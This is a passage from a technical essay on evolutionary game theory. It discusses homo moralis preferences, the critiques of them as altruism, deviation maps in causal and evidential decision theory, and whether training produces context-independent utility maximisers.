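| κ | Cooperate or defect against a cooperator | Cooperate or defect against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 or 5 | 0 or 1 |
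| 0.4 | 3 or 3.4 | 1.2 or 1 |
| 0.6 | 3 or 2.6 | 1.8 or 1 |

With κ = 0.4, she does the opposite of what her partner does. Two such players who act alike can both be choosing best replies only if they randomise.

For a player who randomises, "if the other player did the same" could mean that the other player copies the action she ends up taking, which fits the table, or that the other player randomises separately with the same probabilities. Alger and Weibull's working paper *Homo Moralis* (2012) uses the second reading for games with finitely many actions. *Homo moralis* then never cooperates if κ is at most ¼, always cooperates if κ is at least ⅔, and in between cooperates with probability (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ).

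For κ = ½, she cooperates with probability ⅔. Against a partner who does the same, she values this mixture at 2.56, compared with 2.50 for certain cooperation and 2.33 for certain defection. An expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a gamble between two actions to each of them. As Alger and Weibull point out, these preferences generally violate the expected-utility axioms, so selection on average payoffs can produce agents that a coherence theorem would exclude.

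The result agrees with the theorem about the employer where the two overlap. If a player's payoff doesn't depend on what the other player does, Alger and Weibull show that selfish maximisers resist any type that fails to maximise its payoff, however assortative the matching. If it does depend on the other player, and returns to the player's own action diminish, selfish maximisers can be stable only when σ = 0. (This assumes that newcomers may have any preferences and that selfish players have one settled way of behaving with each other.)

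### Moral or altruistic

An ordinary altruist with weight α maximises π(x, y) + απ(y, x), which includes the other player's actual payoff but no hypothetical payoffs. *Homo Moralis and regular altruists* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2020) disputes that selection favours *homo moralis* over such altruists.

Akdeniz and colleagues begin with a counterexample to the theorem as published. Two players contribute to a public good and σ = ½. *Homo moralis* contributes 1.5 and earns 3.75. A newcomer who is indifferent between contributing 1.45 and 1.55, and picks each half the time, earns about 3.7512. They regard this as a minor failure and repair the theorem by restricting which newcomers it allows.

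A more serious problem appears in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2023). A type counts as stable if it earns more than newcomers in every equilibrium, so it automatically counts as stable when there are no equilibria. This happens in the prisoner's dilemma above when κ = 0.4 and players can't randomise. The definition considers only equilibria in which two players of this type act alike, and here there are none.

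Allowing players to randomise removes the loophole, but the result then depends on what it means for a partner to do "the same". Let σ = κ = 0.4. If *homo moralis* imagines her partner copying the action she ends up taking, the residents cooperate with probability ⅓ and earn 1.89 on average. A newcomer who cooperates half the time earns 1.90 and can invade. If she instead imagines her partner randomising separately with the same probabilities, the residents cooperate with probability 3/7 and no newcomer does better, but altruists with α = 0.4 also cooperate with that probability.

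Akdeniz and colleagues prove that this holds generally. On the second reading, every equilibrium between two stable *homo moralis* players is also an equilibrium between two altruists with α = σ. On the first reading, the two types can behave differently, but then newcomers can invade *homo moralis*, and altruists typically can. So selection does determine how people behave here, and the theorem still gives the right behaviour on the second reading, but it does not establish that people reason morally instead of caring about each other.

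Akdeniz and colleagues also doubt that the model explains human morality. People behave morally towards strangers, with whom they are not assortatively matched, and they are unusually good at inferring each other's preferences, whereas the theorem assumes that preferences are hidden.

### A payoff outside the unilateral context

When the partner defects, a player's unilateral context in this prisoner's dilemma maps cooperating to 0 and defecting to 1. The payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation is not in this context, but *homo moralis* uses it. With κ = 0.6 she cooperates, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is more than 1. If the payoff for mutual cooperation were only 1, cooperating would be worth 0.6 to her and she would defect, although the unilateral context would be the same.

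So no selection function that takes the unilateral context as input describes her. A utility function on pairs (x, p) of an action and a whole context, the sceptic's most permissive option, also fails to describe her, because p does not change either.

We have to enlarge the context, for example by letting each action x lead to the pair (π(x, y), π(x, x)), so that cooperating leads to (0, 3) and defecting to (1, 1). *Homo moralis* is then an ordinary maximiser again, with utility function (1 − κ)r + κs on pairs (r, s), but the second payoff in her "outcome" may never occur.

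*Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) describes a different enlargement, which also works for more than two people. The consumer evaluates a strategy as if each of the others independently switched to it with probability κ. With two other consumers and κ = ½, she gives a weight of ¼ to both switching, ½ to exactly one switching, and ¼ to neither switching. Each strategy then leads to a lottery over what everybody does.

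In *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 2]*, Nardo gives a more general way to change contexts. A player's deviation map takes each action the player could choose to the profile that would result. Composing this map with the game's outcome function gives the player's context. The usual deviation map changes only that player's action. This suits causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would cause.

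Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what choosing it would be evidence for. The deviation map for the two exact copies described earlier therefore takes an action a to the profile (a, a). Nardo proposes giving each player their own deviation map, as another free parameter alongside the selection function.

Here is what each map gives when the partner in fact defects:

| Deviation map | Cooperate | Defect | argmax returns |
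|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0 | 1 | defect |
| Replica | 3 | 1 | cooperate |
| Replica with probability 0.6, otherwise usual | 1.8 | 1 | cooperate |

The last row is *homo moralis* with κ = 0.6. All three players use argmax, and only their deviation maps differ.

*Homo moralis* need not believe that her partner will copy her, so she is not necessarily following evidential decision theory. The correlation between their actions comes from the selection process. When a rare type acts differently from everyone else, each member meets another member with probability σ, and both partners in those meetings act differently. Selection depends on the average payoffs of types, so the mixed deviation map determines how an action is scored, even when no individual can influence anyone else.

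A drawback of Nardo's extra parameter is that we may not be able to tell from an agent's behaviour which map it uses. In the example with σ = 0.4, the altruists and *homo moralis* both cooperate with probability 3/7, but the altruists use the usual map and *homo moralis* uses a mixed one.

### Training over the whole space of selection functions

Nardo suggests studying how the gradient of the loss acts on the whole space of selection functions, to cover the stages of training in which a network does not yet maximise a utility function. A small calculation shows how such a stage can arise.

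Suppose the agent randomises, choosing x in the context p with probability ε(x|p). Its average score is the sum of μ(p) · ε(x|p) · v(p(x)) over all contexts and actions. The slope of this average with respect to ε(x|p) is μ(p) · v(p(x)), so training affects choices more strongly in common contexts than in rare ones.

Suppose the train is on time and the bus late on half of all mornings, and the bus is on time and the train late on 5% of them. A simple learner starts by choosing each with probability ½ in both contexts. Each unit of training multiplies the odds of the punctual choice in context p by e^μ(p), where μ(p) is the fraction of mornings on which p occurs. After 10 units, the learner makes the punctual choice 99.3% of the time when only the train is on time, but only 62% of the time when only the bus is. The attainable outcomes are the same in both contexts, so the learner is not yet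 context-independent, and no utility function on {on time, late} describes it. After 100 units, it makes the punctual choice at least 99.3% of the time in both. If the bus had never been the only punctual choice, the learner would have stayed at 50% in that context however long it trained.

This learner adjusts each context separately, as a look-up table would. A neural network uses the same weights in every context, so what it learns in one affects what it does in others. After many mornings when only the train was on time, a network might take the train in every context, and do worse than chance when only the bus was on time. Or it might learn to compare arrival times, and choose correctly in contexts not seen in training. The score doesn't determine which of these happens, so a theorem about training would also have to use the function from weights to selection functions, the starting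 weights, and the way of measuring the size of a step.

In *Evolution of non-expected utility preferences* (2005), economists took one step in Nardo's direction by letting a type be any best-response rule that meets some standard assumptions, rather than a utility function. Such a rule takes the opponent's strategy and returns the acceptable replies. In a given game, the opponent's strategy determines the unilateral context, so the rule amounts to a selection function for the contexts that can arise in that game. When players can observe each other's types, a stable outcome must still be efficient, as Dekel and colleagues had found for utility functions. In games with two players and two strategies each, every efficient strategy also gives a stable outcome.

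That work shows that one can state and prove selection results without assuming utility functions. But stability only concerns which populations resist newcomers, while Nardo's question is about the path training takes and where it ends. A theorem that answered it would have to fix R before anyone looks at the trained network, since otherwise one could find a utility function to fit any total selection function. It would also have to specify what the network observes, how often each context occurs, and whether other learners change those contexts as they learn. Its conclusion might then be that, with high probability, the trained network chooses from argmax(u∘p) for a single u: R→ℝ, in both training contexts and new ones. The claim about new contexts would have to follow from the assumptions about the network and its training, because all selection functions that agree on the training contexts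 have the same score.
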